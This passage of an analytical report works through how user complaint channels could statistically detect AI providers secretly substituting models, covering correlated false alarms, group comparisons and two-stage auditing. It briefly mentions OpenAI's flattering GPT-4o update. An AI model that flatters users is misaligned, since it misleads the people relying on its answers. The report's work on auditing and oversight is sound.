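How an organisation uses reports matters as much as who can send them. Dai and colleagues contrast two American schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. The bureau concentrates on settling individual complaints, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in them. In the vaccine reporting system VAERS, officials look for side effects that people report more often than usual. Doctors were the first to notice cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, but it took an analysis of many VAERS reports to show that the risk was mainly to younger men.

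The same approach could work for suspected substitutions, even if each user is a poor judge. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a substitution in any week. In a week with no substitutions, the organiser should expect 10 reports. If 100 of the users get a substituted model and 20% of those report it, the organiser should expect 29 reports, 20 from the affected users and nine from the other 900.

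Whether 29 is a clear signal depends on how much the count varies in normal weeks. Let *N* be the number of users and *p* the chance that each reports falsely. One user's report counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the users judge independently, their variances add up:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9

The standard deviation is about 3.1, so the 19 extra reports put the total about six standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce 29 or more reports less than once in a million weeks. A thousand users who each miss 80% of substitutions could therefore together detect one that affects only a tenth of them.

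### When users influence each other

The calculation changes completely if users tend to raise false alarms at the same time. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two users' reports. Each ordered pair of users then adds *ρp*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and there are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Even a small correlation between users' false reports makes the weekly total much more variable. With a correlation of 0.05, if one user reports falsely, the chance that another particular user does so in the same week rises from 1% to about 6%. Because 1,000 users make 999,000 ordered pairs, this raises the variance of the weekly total from 9.9 to about 504, and the standard deviation from about 3 to 22.

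| Correlation between users | Standard deviation in normal weeks | Size of the 19 extra reports, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 22.5 | 0.8 |

Since the count can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 22 around an average of 10 means that the weeks are very uneven. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of correlated reports, nearly half of normal weeks would bring no reports, and about one in nine would bring 29 or more. An organiser who saw 29 reports would have little idea whether they came from a substitution or a rumour.

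Recruiting more users hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.05, the extra reports and the standard deviation both grow almost in proportion to the number of users, so even with a million users the signal would still be less than one standard deviation.

Reports could be correlated for several reasons, most obviously because users read each other's complaints. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, describes a poll in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. But the poll followed Reddit threads that made the same complaint, and people with a grievance had more reason to vote, so the votes do not count as 1,200 independent observations.

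Users can also share a theory about the cause. During the Claude Code complaints in April 2026, many suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save money or free computing power for its Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Benenson mentions a similar theory, that companies degrade their models before releasing new ones because they need the chips for training. People who believe this will look for faults whenever they expect a release, so their false alarms will cluster even if they never talk to each other.

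Finally, many users might report a new model when something else has changed for all of them at once, such as the harness. Their reports would be wrong about the model but still good evidence of a change, so the reporting form should have separate questions for whether the agent seems different and whether the user thinks the model was replaced.

Comparing groups of users can remove much of this problem. Suppose all 100 affected users reach the model through one hosting company. They make up 10% of users but would file 20 of the 29 reports, or 69%. A rumour that reached everybody equally might raise the total as much, but that host's customers would still file only about 10%.

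Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, develop a test of this kind that an organiser can update as each report arrives. It looks for groups whose share of the reports is at least *β* times their share of the users. Groups may differ in how readily they complain, so the method also needs a limit, *b*, on how many more reports per real fault a group files than users in general do:

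risk to the group ÷ average risk ≥ *β* / *b*

In the example, *β* is about 6.9. Even if the host's customers file up to twice as many reports per real fault as other users, their risk must be at least 3.4 times the average. In vaccine and mortgage data, the method correctly found groups already known to face higher risks, using a fraction of the data researchers had originally needed. But its main analysis assumes that reports are independent over time, and a rumour confined to one host's customers would still produce a false result. The comparison also can't help if the affected users share nothing that the form records.

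### A two-stage channel

Since rumours can never be ruled out as a source of users' reports, an organiser could use the reports only to decide when and where to test. In the first stage, a suspicious user would say whether they think the service has changed, a particular model is running, or the model descends from another. They would add the product, the harness version, the host and the advertised model, and save the agent's output. The system would record the time. Users could not see each other's reports or the running total until the week was over.

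If the count passed a threshold the organiser had set in advance, an auditor would begin the second stage by running a statistical test suited to the claim or asking the provider for a provenance record. For a suspected change, the test could compare log-probabilities over time. Only the second stage could lead to a public finding.

The first stage can be noisy under this arrangement. Suppose the threshold is 20 reports. If users judge independently, about 0.3% of normal weeks would reach it, compared with about 97% of weeks with the substitution in the example. If users' judgments have a correlation of 0.05, the beta-binomial model suggests that about 15% of normal weeks would reach it, or about eight a year. If the second-stage test has a 5% false alarm rate, those eight tests would produce a false finding about once every two and a half years. Requiring a second, independent test to agree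 would reduce this to about once in 50 years. Some of these tests cost less than a dollar, so running eight unnecessary ones a year would be a small burden.

In the second stage, the auditor should use saved outputs as clues and collect fresh replies for the test. Users will mostly save outputs that struck them as odd, and these would differ from ordinary outputs even if the model were the same. It would also be better to send the test prompts from the reporting users' own accounts and through the same harness, in case the provider substitutes the model only for certain customers.

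Earlier work offers ways to separate complaints from findings. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes verifying reported flaws automatically and having an independent panel judge them. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of these ideas at the DEF CON hacker conference, where participants had to back their reports with valid statistics and a panel settled disputes.

Counting reports is much less useful for finding an undisclosed base model. Every user has the same model, so there is no unaffected group to compare with and no sudden change to notice. Fifty people who think an agent sounds like Claude may all have noticed the same inherited style. One report that includes a model identifier, like the one that exposed Composer 2, is much stronger evidence. The channel should send any report with specific technical evidence straight to the second stage, even if few other users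 have reported the same thing.

### Arguments about the channel

Coverage is probably the best reason to involve users. If a substitution affects one account in ten at random, an auditor who monitors a single account has a 90% chance of missing it, whereas about 100 of 1,000 users would be affected. An auditor who opened 20 accounts would have an 88% chance of including at least one affected account, but this approach fails if the provider chooses accounts by how people work, as DeepSeek allegedly did.

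Reporting also takes users little effort, since they are already working with the agent and could file a report in a few minutes. Somebody still has to read the reports, but at ten minutes each, the ten false reports in a normal week would take a reviewer less than two hours. People who receive reports want more detail than people who write them want to give. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have between seven and 53 questions. The channel could ask only a few and have software fill in the time, version and settings.

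Users give agents real tasks that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, and their complaints can reveal faults that a company's own evaluations miss, as happened with Anthropic's bugs in 2025. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which describes a platform for community evaluation of language models, treats what users wanted to do and whether they thought it worked as central evidence. But one failure on a real task is weak evidence about the model, so users could also give the agent the same small task every week and save the result.

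However, a channel could make rumours look official. Blind reports would stop users from copying each other within the channel, but users could still have read complaints on Reddit first. The form could ask whether they had already seen complaints elsewhere, and the organiser could then count the reports from people who hadn't. Some users would answer incorrectly, but a signal that appeared only among people who had seen complaints would deserve little trust.

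Brand loyalty is harder to deal with because people may not know it affects them. Someone who dislikes Google may find fault with Gemini every week. The organiser could compare each person's reports with their usual rate, giving little weight to a constant critic's reports and more to an unexpected report from a satisfied customer. This wouldn't help if a company did something that annoyed many customers at once.

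A false accusation could do lasting harm to an honest company, so there is good reason to keep the first-stage reports confidential, give the provider a chance to respond, and publish the test's error rate along with its result. But confidentiality also limits public pressure. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update partly because so many people complained in public. If a company ignored a confidential finding, the organiser would need to be free to publish it.

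Saved outputs can contain a customer's code, passwords or medical details. The user could keep them and send only a *hash*, a short value calculated from the file, to a service that records when it arrived. In a later dispute, the user could show the relevant part to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash for the original file to check that nobody had edited it since. The hash can't prove that the provider wrote the output, so the user would need the provider's digital signature for that.

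Rival companies would have a motive to send false reports. In a normal week with ten reports, ten fake ones would reach the threshold of 20. An organiser could make this harder, but not impossible, by accepting reports only from people who had proved that they used the product. The second stage offers better protection because a rival can trigger a test but can't easily change its outcome, so the main damage would be wasted tests.

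The most difficult objection is that providers control the logs. A company accused of substitution could deny it, hand over selected records, or restore the genuine model before anyone tested it. Quick tests and signed replies would make this harder. If neither were available, the auditor should report the question as open and not treat a refusal as proof of guilt, since a company may have legitimate reasons to protect its records. Even a good channel would leave some cases unsettled, particularly those involving secret models, because the accused company holds the only reference copy.

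Several of these problems depend on who runs the channel. Dai and colleagues distinguish between the company that makes a system, an organisation that uses it, and an outsider. The maker can check its own records but may ignore bad news, while an outsider is independent but sees little beyond the reports. An organisation that uses the system may be the best one to start with. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects doctors' complaints about software that writes their notes. An employer with 1,000 developers could keep all the outputs in-house, test from its own accounts, and demand answers under its contract. But its developers talk to each other, so their reports might be more correlated than those of strangers.

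### Measuring users' skill

The 1% and 20% figures are invented, and the channel's value depends on the real figures. An organiser could measure these with labelled control sessions, in which software secretly picks the model and records which one. Users would agree to this beforehand and do their ordinary work. After each session, they would say whether they thought the model was the usual one, which model they suspected, and how sure they were.

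Perhaps 95% of sessions should use the normal model, because people who expect frequent substitutions will report more of them. Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many sessions. If users raised no false alarms in 300 unchanged sessions, their true rate could still be as high as 1% per session. One person would need a long time to complete 300 sessions, but 100 users could do three each, which would give an average rate for the group. The organiser should also change the harness but not the model in some sessions, to find out whether users are noticing the model or the harness. Showing the wrong model name in other sessions would reveal how much users rely on the label.

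Users should learn the answers only after the measurement is over. Immediate feedback would probably make them better, as it did for the Czech readers, so the skill being measured would change during the test. A second round after they see the answers would show whether they had learned anything.

Control sessions would also identify the best judges, who may be more useful than a larger group of ordinary users. Suppose 100 selected users have a 60% hit rate and the same 1% weekly false alarm rate, and ten of them get a substituted model. With a threshold of five reports, they would detect the substitution about 91% of the time, with false triggers in about 0.3% of normal weeks. That is nearly as good as the 1,000 ordinary users. With a correlation of 0.05, the selected users would do much better than the larger group, because their extra reports would be 2.4 standard deviations above normal,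 compared with 0.8.

The organiser could estimate the correlation itself from weekly counts during periods when nothing is known to have changed:

*ρ* = (observed variance / *Np*(1 − *p*) − 1) / (*N* − 1)

If the counts for 1,000 users had a standard deviation of 10, for example, the correlation would be about 0.009. Rumours are occasional, so an estimate from a few quiet weeks could be far too low. A year of counts would be much safer.

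With measured rates, the organiser could also estimate how many users a substitution had affected. Dai, Gradu and colleagues derive a formula that, for a single group of users, amounts to

share affected = (share who report − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

In the original example, 2.9% of users report, so the estimate is (2.9 − 1) / (20 − 1), or 10%, which is correct. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, the same 29 reports would imply that only 5% of users were affected, and if it were 2.9%, they would be no evidence of a substitution.
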